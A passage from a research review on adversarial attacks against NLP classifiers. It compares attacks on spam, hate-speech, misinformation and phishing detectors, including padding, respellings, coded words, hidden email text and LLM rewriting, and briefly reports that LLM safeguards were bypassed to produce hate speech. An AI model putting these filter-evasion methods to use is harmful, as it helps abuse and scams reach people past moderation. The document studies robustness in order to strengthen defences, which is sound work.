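- Misinformation: news reports mixed with satire and, in one of the datasets, hoaxes and propaganda.
- Disinformation: product reviews, some of them fake.
- Toxicity: tweets (HSOL) and comments on Wikipedia (Jigsaw2018), some of them abusive.
- Spam: emails from two public collections, Enron and SpamAssassin.
- Sensitive information: short passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, some of which experts had labelled as sensitive.

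Not all of this data involves attackers. Some of the satire comes from the Onion, which publishes its jokes openly and has no filter to evade. The label in Amazon-LB, one of the review datasets, records only whether a review is verified, and an unverified reviewer may be sincere.

Chen and colleagues ran six attacks on BERT-base, a standard version of BERT, and each had access only to the model's decisions. Five were already published, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, a 2018 program that misspells words. They designed the sixth, ROCKET, to imitate ordinary abusers. ROCKET makes small changes to spelling and spacing, and pads the text with distracting words that are common in harmless messages. It uses no dictionary or language model.

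These are the results on HSOL, the dataset of abusive tweets. Three annotators scored validity from 0 (the abuse is gone) to 2 (the abuse is fully preserved). The last column is the success rate multiplied by half the validity score.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Validity | Success × validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 | 5% |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 | 5% |
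| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 | 10% |
| PSO | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 | 23% |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 | 44% |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 18.5 | 1.98 | 72% |

By this estimate, ROCKET gets text that is still abusive past the filter about seven times as often as BERT-Attack. The product is only a rough guide, because the annotators judged 100 texts per attack from the two toxicity datasets together, and validity on HSOL alone may differ. The validity scores are also averages rather than shares of texts. A score of 1 means that the meaning is ambiguous, so BERT-Attack's average of 0.35 could mean that 17.5% of its texts kept the abuse intact, or that none did and 35% were ambiguous. ROCKET's average of 1.98 leaves much less uncertainty, since at least 98% of its texts must have scored 2.

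ROCKET's lead on tweets comes from padding, though. The tweets average 14 words, and ROCKET added 180 copies of a friendly word to each. This padding accounts for nearly all of the 1,083 single-character edits that separate the average altered tweet from its original. Twitter limited ordinary posts to 280 characters at the time, so nobody could have posted the results as ordinary tweets. DeepWordBug, which adds no padding, fooled the classifier more often than ROCKET but left the abuse intact less often.

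### The other datasets

The rest of Advbench gives the critics less support. These are success rates, with DeepWordBug again in its stronger setting:

| Dataset | Task | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | Misinformation | 7.0% | 0.2% | 7.2% |
| SATNews | Misinformation | 30.6% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Amazon-LB | Disinformation | 43.0% | 12.4% | 38.7% |
| CGFake | Disinformation | 94.6% | 68.8% | 97.2% |
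| HSOL | Toxicity | 56.8% | 85.4% | 72.4% |
| Jigsaw2018 | Toxicity | 40.4% | 57.6% | 64.2% |
| SpamAssassin | Spam | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Enron | Spam | 1.4% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| EDENCE | Sensitive information | 90.3% | 79.9% | 84.5% |
| FAS | Sensitive information | 92.4% | 77.6% | 82.0% |

BERT-Attack and ROCKET each have the higher success rate on five of the ten datasets, but ROCKET needed fewer queries on all ten, often by a factor of seven or more. ROCKET also scores higher for validity, though Chen and colleagues had people rate that only for toxicity and fake reviews. The gap between crude edits and word swaps is smaller on fake reviews. PSO, a word-substitution attack, scored 1.56 out of 2 for validity there and succeeded on 67.2% of the CGFake reviews. Multiplying its success rate by its validity as a fraction of the maximum gives 52%, compared with 87% for ROCKET. These scores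 are generous, since a fake review can count as valid without being believable.

Almost every attack fails on spam. The emails average about 300 words, and attack success rates in the table generally fall as texts get longer, perhaps because a long text gives the classifier more clues than an attack can remove. The Enron collection may also be too easy for the classifier. Its legitimate messages come from the mailboxes of one company's employees and its spam comes from elsewhere, so a classifier can score 99.7% by learning what that company's mail looks like. An attacker would then have to make spam read like an Enron employee's mail, which synonyms and typos don't do. These results are weak evidence about whether a spammer who writes from scratch could beat a modern mail filter.

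Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they attacked only one kind of model. They drew ROCKET's rules from real posts, practitioners and earlier papers, but also from their own intuition about attackers. They then chose the padding words and the amount of padding for each task according to how well the attack worked, so the comparison favours ROCKET.

The decision-only rule also put most of the word attacks at a disadvantage. TextFooler, for example, needs scores to decide which words to replace first. By 2021 other researchers had published a word-substitution attack designed for decision-only access, which Chen and colleagues include in their literature survey but not in their experiments. TextFooler's 10.4% therefore shows how badly a score-based attack does without scores, and is weaker evidence against word substitution in general.

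### When the attacker can see scores

Attackers can realistically get a filter's scores in some cases. A forum may rely on a moderation service such as Google's Perspective or OpenAI's Moderation, which anyone with a free key could query for scores. The attacker would not know the forum's threshold, but could test wording on the same model without posting anything.

*HateBench* (2025) reports attacks on three hate-speech detectors: Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate, an open model. The attacks started from 120 hateful statements written by language models that all three detectors had flagged. TextFooler succeeded on 96.6% to 97.5% of them. Depending on the detector, people judged 73% to 93% of a sample of its outputs to be as hateful as the originals and aimed at the same group.

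Most of the failures came from swapping the name of the group. When the researchers barred TextFooler from changing those words, it still succeeded on 85.2% of the statements against Perspective and about 95% against the other two detectors, and at least 95% of the sampled outputs stayed equally hateful. The product of success rate and validity is between 81% and 95%. For DeepWordBug it is between 59% and 64%, so word substitution beats misspelling here, the reverse of the result on HSOL. The two studies used different texts and detectors, which may explain part of the reversal.

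Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) independently repeated the work in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and confirmed the main findings. Six of the original 120 statements had passed OpenAI's detector before any changes, because the original study used one threshold to select texts and another to judge the attacks. On a new sample, success rates were about six percentage points lower on average.

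OpenAI had meanwhile replaced its detector, and attack success rates were about five percentage points lower on the new version, though the restricted TextFooler's fell by 13. DeepWordBug was the least effective attack on the new detector but still succeeded 71% of the time, and Becker and colleagues judged 80% of a small sample of its successes to be as hateful as the originals. *All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) reports separate experiments that got 86.8% of hateful texts past deep-learning detectors without access to the models' internals. Hate-speech detectors therefore remain vulnerable to both kinds of edit, and which kind works better depends heavily on what the attacker can see.

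### The price of asking

TextFooler needed 329 queries per text against Perspective, and the free service allowed one query per second, so attacking each text would take about five and a half minutes. Making that many queries is not much of an obstacle for someone with one message to send, but it is a much bigger one if every query is a post on the site itself.

Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, argue that a website would easily recognise hundreds of submissions that differ by a single word. They conclude that an attack is practical only if the attacker tries out changes on a local copy of the classifier and submits just the finished text. They did not test how well a site can spot these submissions or whether an attacker could spread them over many accounts.

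They also found that small changes are easy to counter if the attacker sends only the finished text. Their defence classifies 100 random samples of the text, each containing 30% of it, and takes a majority vote. TextFooler alters so few words that it leaves most of the evidence in each sample intact. On IMDB, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 91.3% to 1%, and the vote raised it to 78.1%. Keeping changes to a minimum, as the standard rules require, therefore makes an attack easier to defend against.

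Rusert and Srinivasan assume, in the attacker's favor, that the attacker's copy of the detector is exact. In practice the attacker has to build the copy, which *HateBench* tested. The researchers collected a detector's answers to about 5,800 texts, trained a model to reproduce them, and ran TextFooler on that model. They then submitted each altered text to the real detector once. The attack succeeded on 47% of texts for Perspective, 33% for Moderation and 50% for TweetHate. When they trained the model on answers to only 100 texts, the rate for TweetHate fell to 23%. The attacker needs to make the training queries only once, and if the forum uses a public service, the forum's owners never see them.

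Query limits are a problem for crude attacks too. ROCKET's average of 18.5 queries on HSOL means about 18 rejected posts, and many sites would block an account before then. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) capped the older attacks at ten queries on eight of the Advbench datasets. On HSOL, TextFooler's success rate dropped to 0.2% and DeepWordBug's to 7.1%. ROCKET was not tested but would presumably lose many of its successes as well. Human abusers have one advantage over all these programs, which is that they can reuse a misspelling that gets through, whereas TextFooler, for example, starts a new search for every text.

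### Attacks without queries

In Na and colleagues' own attack, the attacker submits a text once, with no queries beforehand. The attack keeps the first half of an existing text and has GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, write a new second half. A stand-in classifier, trained on a different dataset for the same task, steers GPT-2 towards words that should produce the wrong label.

On sensitive information, this attack succeeded 54.6% of the time for EDENCE and 43.3% for FAS, while no rival attack with ten queries exceeded 10%. It again rarely succeeded on spam, at 5.1% for SpamAssassin and 0.7% for Enron. Replacing BERT with larger language models as the classifier didn't make the filters reliably safer. Of the four models Na and colleagues tried, each with seven to nine billion parameters, three let through more than 42% of the altered HSOL texts.

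An attack that discards half of the original text may also discard the information the attacker wanted to pass on. In one of the paper's examples, an email says that two people were part of "enrons office of the chairman". After the attack, they are "part of the same enrons group". If the leak was about who sat in the chairman's office, the attack has deleted it. Four readers gave the FAS texts 3.84 out of 5 for preserving meaning and found them slightly more natural than the originals. They could tell whether a text was sensitive 82% of the time, compared with 84% for the originals. But a text can still look sensitive after it has lost the secret. Na and colleagues found that keeping less of the original raised the success rate and lowered the similarity of meaning, so part of the attack's success may come from having less to preserve.

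### Rewriting with a language model

Larger language models can reword a whole text while keeping its point. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite political claims to mislead automated fact-checkers, which look up evidence and then rule a claim true or false. The attack used only the fact-checker's verdicts and was limited to ten queries per claim. After each failure, a second copy of GPT-4o revised the instructions for the next attempt.

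Bethany and colleagues' GPT-4o attack reversed the verdict on 20% to 40% of the claims that three modern fact-checkers had judged correctly, and on 97% for ClaimBuster, an older system that matches keywords. TextFooler, DeepWordBug and two similar attacks reversed at most 3.9% on the modern systems. Bethany and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven, because the older attacks need scores and so had to search on a stand-in model, while GPT-4o got answers from the real target. They try to correct for this by testing a simpler version of their attack that never revises its instructions, and it still reversed 15% to 36%. But that version also queried the real target, so its results don't show how much of the gap is due to better access.

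The rewrites tended to be longer and more hedged than the originals, with words such as "reportedly" and "potentially". Some may therefore not be valid attacks, because hedging can change a claim's meaning. "The senator reportedly took the money" can be true when "the senator took the money" is false. Software checked every rewrite for changes of meaning, using thresholds the researchers had set from human judgements of 200 other pairs, but nobody rated the successful attacks themselves. When GPT-4o simplified each claim before it went to the fact-checker, the success rate fell by about half on two of the modern systems and by 65% on the third.

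*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with better evidence on whether rewriting preserves meaning. People and Llama 3.3, an open language model, rewrote personal stories to fool a classifier that separates true accounts from invented ones. Each attacker had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's confidence after each. Llama made invented stories pass as true 90.6% of the time, compared with 52.7% for people. Llama reached its best version after 2.4 attempts on average, and people after 4.2. Independent readers found that Llama's versions fitted a summary of the story as well as the originals did.

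When the goal was to make true stories look invented, Llama succeeded only 4.2% of the time and people 52.2%. Pfründer and colleagues' analysis of the texts suggests that Llama makes much the same changes whatever the goal, and that these changes happen to make this classifier more likely to label a story as true. This helps an attacker who wants to pass off false stories as true, but rewriting with a language model may not help every attacker. The CGFake classifier, for example, detects computer-generated reviews, and a language model's rewrite could well make a review easier to detect.

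Hate speech is harder to rewrite. In the *HateBench* experiments, a small language model paraphrased hateful statements and got 82% to 94% of them past the detectors with fewer than 20 queries each. But only 35% to 44% of the sampled paraphrases were still equally hateful, far fewer than for TextFooler. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which describes using a language model to clean up toxic posts, notes that some posts cannot be made non-toxic without changing their meaning. Similarly, a troll who rewords an insult to get it past a filter may make it no longer insulting.

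### Whether attackers have the tools

In 2022 Chen and colleagues considered paraphrase attacks unlikely in practice because they require a paraphrasing model, which ordinary abusers didn't have. That is no longer a good reason, since Llama 3.3 is free to download and Bethany and colleagues paid 30 to 50 cents per claim for GPT-4o. Rewriting a million emails separately at that price would cost at least $300,000, but a scammer can send one successful version to a million people.

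Safeguards in commercial models only partly prevent misuse. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 refused when asked whether it could generate spam, yet the paper's test set includes spam written by AI. The newer OpenAI models in Becker and colleagues' test produced no hate speech, even with two known ways to bypass their safeguards. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model small enough to run on a home computer, produced it in 1,253 of 1,836 responses.

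The argument that attackers lack the skill for word substitution was already weak in 2022, because free software libraries included TextFooler and similar attacks, and Chen and colleagues used one themselves. Their other two arguments, that word substitution takes too many queries and loses the attacker's meaning, have held up better. A fluent rewrite can now get past a filter in a handful of attempts, where TextFooler needs hundreds, and it also suits fraud and false news, which readers have to find believable. For plain abuse, a misspelled insult still takes less effort and keeps more of its force.

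Rewriting text takes little effort, so real attacks don't have to be crude, but that doesn't make the synonym list a better model of an attacker. The successful rewrites in Bethany and colleagues' study were 28% to 54% longer than the original claims, so no perturbation set built from one-for-one word swaps contains them.

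## What human attackers do when no substitution rule binds them

In most experiments so far, researchers decided what the attacker could change, and a program made the changes. People who want to get a message past a filter decide for themselves what to change. Public posts and security companies' reports describe some of their methods. Researchers have also paid people to attack classifiers under controlled conditions.

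### Respelled words

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 respellings from over 18 million sentences written by internet users. Their program finds respellings by sound, building on an old method for indexing surnames. That method keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" get the same code. Le and colleagues extended it to recognise look-alikes such as "0" for "o" and "@" for "a". The program treats two words as versions of each other if their codes match and they differ by only a character or so.

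People alter words more inventively than most attack programs do. They capitalise part of a word to give it a second meaning ("democRATs"), split words with hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), repeat letters ("diiirty") or spell words as they sound ("republikan").

Le and colleagues also had three attack programs misspell offensive words in every way the programs could, then searched for those misspellings in real comments. For Reddit, they used five common insults and counted a spelling only if at least 50 people had used it. For news sites, they used more than 3,000 offensive words and searched 34 million comments.

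| Source of the misspellings | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger, which imitates typos | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% |
| VIPER, which swaps in accented letters | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% |
| Le and colleagues' collection | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% |

The last row has an advantage because its spellings came from people's posts. The low figures for the programs are more informative, because they show that a crude attack isn't necessarily realistic. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on abusive tweets, DeepWordBug fooled the classifier more often than any other attack, yet almost nobody writes the misspellings it produces.

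When Le and colleagues used their collection as a list of permitted replacements and searched it in the usual way, the attack fooled BERT 82.7% of the time and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, 90.7% of the time. So a fixed list doesn't have to consist of synonyms. Researchers could compute certificates for a list of observed respellings just as they do for neighbours in a space of word vectors. But the list would never be complete, since anyone can make a new respelling by repeating a letter once more.

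*RTD-Guard* dismissed typos as a threat because spell-checkers catch them. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, tested this on respellings from the same kind of collection. They used software to insert one respelling into each of about 2,000 comments, and paid raters removed the ones that looked wrong, which left 1,339. Google's spelling corrector did best of the four tested, restoring 75.5% of the altered words. It handled odd capitals almost perfectly but restored only 32.2% of words with special characters, such as "st*pid". The test probably overstates how well the correctors work, because the raters rejected more than 30% of the comments with special characters or missing letters, often the hardest to read.

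*NoisyHate* also shows that published attacks can lose their effect over time. An earlier paper had reported that writing "idiiot" for "idiot" cut a comment's toxicity score on Google's Perspective from 0.84 to 0.20. In 2022 the same altered comment scored 0.88. A comment with "mo.ron" had risen from 0.13 to 0.86, though one with "bullshkt" had risen only to 0.55. These are a few hand-picked examples, and Google could have trained its model on famous cases like them, so they are weak evidence of how Perspective handles unpublished respellings.

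### Coded words

Some people replace whole words, as TikTok users do when they write "unalive" for "die". This is word substitution in form, but a synonym list compiled from ordinary text would not contain the swap, and it works only because the audience has learned the code. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of respellings from Reddit and Twitter, notes that altered names of religions and nationalities, such as "mus-lim", often appear in bullying and racist posts. Readers of these posts are also meant to recognise the original word immediately.

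The largest count of such alterations comes from China. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, extracted the captions from 200,913 videos that retell film plots, taken from 96 YouTube channels. Most of these channels also publish on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao looked for words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters, much as an English speaker might write "p0l1ce". About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained at least one. Creators altered words about killing most often, but still in only 5.5% of uses. These figures are lower bounds because Zhao did not count emojis, missing words or nicknames such as "Uncle Hat" for the police.

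The narrators in these videos still say the original word aloud. Viewers therefore get both the original and altered versions at once, and the creator has no reason to hide the difference from them.

Creators also seem to know little about the filter they are trying to evade. Zhao restored the original words in a sample of the captions and ran them through two commercial tools that creators use to check their text before posting. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and most of the words they flagged were ones that creators had left unchanged. A Douyin vice president has said that the platform's word restrictions apply only to e-commerce and that other lists of banned words are rumours. Creators are guessing at what the filter blocks, with less information than even an attacker with decision-only access would have.

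Many people who disguise words to get past a filter aren't attackers in the usual sense. Klug, Steen and Yurechko interviewed TikTok creators who write words such as "le$bean" for "lesbian" because they expect the platform to penalise harmless posts on unwelcome subjects. A filter that lets such a post through has made the right decision. Robustness tests that start from abusive text leave these users out, and a filter that learned to decode every respelling could cause the wrongful removals they were trying to avoid. Others on TikTok have worse aims. *The TikTok Caliphate* (Karo, Divon and Hallinan, 2026) studies how supporters of ISIS and al-Qaeda evade moderation there.

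### Text that only the filter reads

Spammers can make very large changes to an email's text without the recipient seeing them. They set added text in a font size of zero or push it off the edge of the screen, but a filter that reads the email's source code still processes it. *Too salty to handle*, a report by Cisco's security research group Talos on emails from March 2024 to July 2025, calls this "hidden text salting" and describes it as widespread in malicious email. One scam that impersonated PayPal contained the invisible sentence "Great news, we've got your order". Another email hid French words in an English message, and Microsoft's software misidentified the language as a result. Attackers also put invisible characters between the letters of brand names, so that a filter searching for "Norton" doesn't find it.

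Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails with hidden filler text between April and mid-July 2026. Recipients saw an offer of expiring reward points or gift cards. The filter also received random stories and project notes, with many words such as "puppy" and "book" meant to dilute words such as "rewards" and "expires". The attackers hid the filler in several ways at once, in case a filter or mail program undid one of them. According to Barracuda, language models make it easy to write different filler for every email.

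Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of an attack that needed indistinguishable changes, but padding a phishing message with hidden text comes close. The phisher has a strong reason to hide the padding, because an offer followed by an unrelated story would fool few people. Chen and colleagues' ROCKET attack pads its texts in the same way but leaves the padding visible.

Attackers who hide text in an email aren't limited to word substitution, because they write the original message and can add as much as they like. In Huang and colleagues' work on deletions, the average certificate for spam covered about six word edits, while Barracuda describes an invisible story of 400 words surrounding 20 dangerous ones. The most direct defence is to remove whatever the recipient can't see before the email is filtered, as Cisco Talos recommends, and robustness to synonyms doesn't help with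 that.

Spammers reword the visible text too. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that AI-written spam emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones. It also shows spam emails that look like variants of one message, and suggests that attackers are testing which wording gets past filters and attracts more clicks. If so, the number of queries is a poor measure of what the attack costs a spammer, because each version sent is both a query and a real attempt that can earn money if it gets through.

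### Phishing pages and the people they fool

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether attackers use the mathematical methods that research papers attribute to them. They found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then obtained data from a security company whose software uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which were left to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that the industry had known for decades.

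They also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. The system also takes time to respond and combines the results of different layers, so a blocked spammer can't easily tell which change was responsible, which a program like TextFooler needs to know.

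Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, took 100 of the pages from the same company, some with blurred logos or patterned backgrounds, and tested whether pages like these still fool people. They recruited 470 participants and showed each one 15 web page screenshots from well-known brands, about half of them phishing. One group saw ordinary phishing pages. The other group's phishing pages were drawn from 28 of the company's pages that matched the chosen brands and from pages the researchers had altered to get past their own detector.

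| Phishing page | Share of viewings in which participants recognised it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| From the company's detector | 63% |
| Altered with a new background | 50% |
| Altered with images at the bottom | 53% |
| Altered with a visible password | 56% |
| Altered with random typos | 85% |

This kind of evidence was missing from the dispute between Chen and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues over whether attackers need to avoid suspicion. Ordinary phishing pages fooled people in 49% of viewings, and pages with typos in only 15%. To make up for that, a phisher who adds typos has to get about 3.3 times as many pages past the filter. The researchers' detector caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages, so about 2% got through. Typos would still help the phisher if they raised that share above about 6.5%. But a new background got pages past the same detector without making people more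 suspicious, so a sensible phisher would change the background instead.

The participants knew that they were looking for phishing, which makes people more careful than usual and may exaggerate how much typos help them spot it. The result for the company's pages is also unclear, because Yuan and colleagues say these pages got past the detector, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues say the detector's output for them was uncertain. The company's pages also covered only eight brands, compared with fifteen for the ordinary pages, so the difference between 51% and 63% may partly reflect which brands people saw.

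### What these records miss

A security company can only count the attacks that it recognises. Barracuda's million emails are ones that its researchers identified, and the company sells protection against them. The 9,000 phishing pages are ones that a detector was uncertain about, so they exclude any page that it confidently accepted. Apruzzese and colleagues are careful about whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)".

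The gap is especially wide for synonyms. Anyone can see that "pass word" has been altered, but when a spammer replaces "prize" with "award", the result is an ordinary English sentence, and an analyst who has never seen the first version can't know that there was one. Neither collection of respellings could have caught a synonym, because Le and colleagues' program matches words that sound alike and Zhao counted only words with Latin letters. People noticed the tortured phrases in scientific papers only because the synonyms were absurd.

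If analysts recognise respellings more often than careful rewording, their records can greatly overstate how common respelling is. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 evasive posts use respellings and another 500 use careful rewording, and that analysts recognise 80% of the first group and 2% of the second. They will record 400 respellings and 10 rewordings, and conclude that about 98% of evasive posts use respellings.

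The records can also overstate the number of attacks, since someone who writes "democRATs" may want to insult a party rather than evade a filter. Field data therefore prove that certain methods exist and set a minimum for how common they are. They refute the claim that attackers must make small changes, and they show that many attackers don't bother with synonyms, but not that few use them.

### Word swaps by hand

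Experiments with recruited people avoid this problem, because the researchers see every attempt, including the failures. In the study by Mozes and colleagues, 43 crowdworkers attacked a RoBERTa classifier by replacing single words in 170 IMDB reviews. After each change, they saw the classifier's confidence, and colours showed them which words most affected its prediction. The researchers then ran four attack programs on the same reviews.

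| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

Multiplying the first two columns suggests that people produced a valid attack for roughly 28% of the reviews, compared with 92% for TextFooler. But people used far fewer queries than TextFooler, even though the researchers asked them for at least 15 attempts per review.

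That advantage is smaller than it appears, because the query counts for people leave out the queries the interface uses to colour the words. The interface makes one query per word, which adds about 215 for an IMDB review of average length and brings the total to around 226. TextFooler's count of 515 already includes the queries it uses to rank words. People still needed fewer queries than any of the programs, but the total was about half of TextFooler's and only slightly below BAE's. A person attacking a real website would not have coloured words as a guide and might do worse.

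The workers' practice tasks suggest how much the rules limited them. They fooled the classifier 80% of the time when they wrote their own reviews, and 86% of the time when they replaced words in someone else's review without having to preserve its meaning. When they had to preserve meaning and grammar, the rate fell to 49%, and a few language researchers did even worse on the same task. Mozes and colleagues did not analyse the practice reviews further, so some of the self-written reviews that fooled the classifier may have been unclear in sentiment to people too. But the pattern fits the critics' view that attackers have little reason to accept a substitution rule if they can write something new.

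### Collecting attacks in rounds

Other researchers have dropped the substitution rule altogether and asked people to write whatever fools a model. The best-known collection is *Adversarial NLI* (2020), or ANLI. Its task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, describe how such a collection proceeds:

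1. Researchers train a model on ordinary examples.
2. People write new examples and keep those that the model gets wrong. In ANLI, they receive a passage and write only the statement.
3. The researchers add these examples to the training data and train the model again.
4. People attack the new model, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a passage says a library closed in 1998 after forty years. A writer might try the statement "The library opened in the 1950s", which is true but requires subtraction to verify. No list of synonyms would produce this attack, since it exploits a weakness in reasoning rather than an unfamiliar word. Other people check the writer's intended answer, because the model's mistake counts only if the writer is right.

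*Trick Me If You Can* (2019) applied a similar idea to quiz questions. Trivia enthusiasts wrote questions while an interface showed them the model's guesses and the words that led to those guesses. The finished questions looked ordinary to human players, but the models failed on them. *Dynabench* (2021) is an online platform for running rounds of data collection on several tasks, including hate speech.

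These collections have their own threat model, in which the writer starts from nothing or from a fixed passage, may write anything with a clear correct answer, and succeeds if the model gets it wrong. This is much closer to how a spammer works than swapping words in a stranger's review is. But a writer who tests a model's arithmetic has no payload to deliver and nobody to deceive. ANLI and the quiz questions therefore measure comprehension, which is also what defenders of word substitution say their own tests measure. Only tasks such as hate speech detection bear directly on security.

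Sinha and colleagues trained a version of BERT on human attacks from the first round of ANLI and tested it on that round and the next two. It got 44.1% of the first round's test examples right, but only 32.5% and 29.4% in the later rounds, about what guessing among three answers would achieve. Some of the drop is to be expected, because the writers in later rounds were trying to fool stronger models. On hate speech there was no drop. The chance that the model ranked a hateful post above a harmless one was 0.76 for the current round and 0.77 for a later one. Defences against human attacks therefore seem to go out of date much faster on some tasks than on others.

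### How far to trust recruited attackers

The results also depend on who the attackers are and what they stand to gain. Mozes and colleagues paid workers $12.40 for a job they expected to take less than an hour. The final task alone took 111 minutes on average, so workers earned less than $7 an hour on average, though a few very slow workers may have raised the average time. Someone paid that little has a reason to accept the first change that flips the label, even if it spoils the review, whereas a phisher loses money on a message that no longer works. The low pay may be part of why so many of the successes changed the sentiment.

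Skill also matters. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past detectors. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit, while the third-placed team was the first. Query counts alone don't capture this trade-off between queries and human time. None of the research papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed measured the human effort an attack takes.

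Testing with recruited attackers can't establish a limit on the worst case. Suppose 300 independent attempts against a filter all fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably below 1%. That result is useful, but it applies only to similar attempts by similar people. A certificate, by contrast, covers every member of a perturbation set, however skilled the attacker.

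Even a 1% success rate may not be safe. If 300 attackers each try once at that rate, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, and the others can then copy the attack. Sinha and colleagues write that synthetic attacks on text fail to capture two behaviors of real attackers, who learn from each other's successes and change much more of the text.

The main obstacle to further rounds is cost, which Sinha and colleagues say grows as models get larger and people find more uses for them. Some researchers now train programs to imitate human attacks, and people also test chat models by hand in a similar way. Researchers still use the old rounds as fixed tests. Sinha and colleagues used the later rounds of ANLI to stand in for future attackers and did not collect new attacks on the models they had retrained. A model's score on such a test measures how well it handles what people wrote to fool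 earlier models. Someone attacking the retrained model would see its answers and could look for different mistakes.

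## Whether robustness to word swaps carries over to other attacks

Much of the dispute over word substitution would disappear if robustness to it carried over to other attacks, because synonym lists would then be useful even if they were as artificial as their critics say. Classifiers that resist synonym swaps might also resist misspelled insults and padded spam, or training on synonym swaps might make them do so. If neither is true, a high score is evidence of robustness only to synonym swaps.

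### What a good score predicts

Salman and several co-authors compared how spam filters cope with different changes to the same kind of message. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), they sent altered text messages to three phone apps that filter spam. These are the apps' accuracies:

| App | Unaltered | Substituted words | Changed spacing | Look-alike letters |
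|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 72.5% | 47.3% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 68.6% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 72.2% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

Of the three apps, Mezo does best on substituted words, by a small margin, and worst on changed spacing. All three lose far more accuracy to spacing changes than to word substitution, so testing only word substitution would badly understate how much a spammer can lower accuracy by changing the spacing.

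The researchers also trained seven detectors of their own. BERT caught 97.2% of spam with substituted words but only 41.3% of spam with look-alike letters from other alphabets. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, caught 72.7% and 72.4%. Three simpler detectors caught less than 15% in both tests. The word-substitution test therefore identified the very weak detectors, but it ranked BERT above the LSTM, which did better on look-alike letters. Ten filters and one kind of message are a small sample, but there is little reason here to treat a word-substitution score as a general measure of robustness.

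### From word swaps to misspellings

Even if the score predicts little, training on word swaps could still help. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains the most direct test. The researchers trained BERT to classify sentences from film reviews. To harden it, they trained one version on the output of TextGrad, an attack that replaces tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the model's gradients to choose them. They trained another on the output of Charmer, their own attack, which edits characters. They then attacked each version with TextFooler and with Charmer, limiting Charmer to one character change per sentence.

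| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | TextFooler's success | Charmer's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 95.16% | 64.02% |
| On token swaps | 80.94% | 71.36% | 67.34% |
| On character edits | 87.20% | 95.17% | 20.34% |

Training on token swaps or character attacks helped only against the kind of attack used in training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also write that training on token swaps makes character attacks more successful. That is less certain, because the success rate rose by 3.3 points and the standard deviation across five training runs was almost five points.

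Robust accuracy is more informative here because it also counts errors on unaltered text. Against Charmer, it is 92.43 × (1 − 0.6402), or 33%, after ordinary training and 80.94 × (1 − 0.6734), or 26%, after training on token swaps. Training this classifier against word swaps therefore made it less accurate on misspelled text, mostly because it became less accurate on unaltered text.

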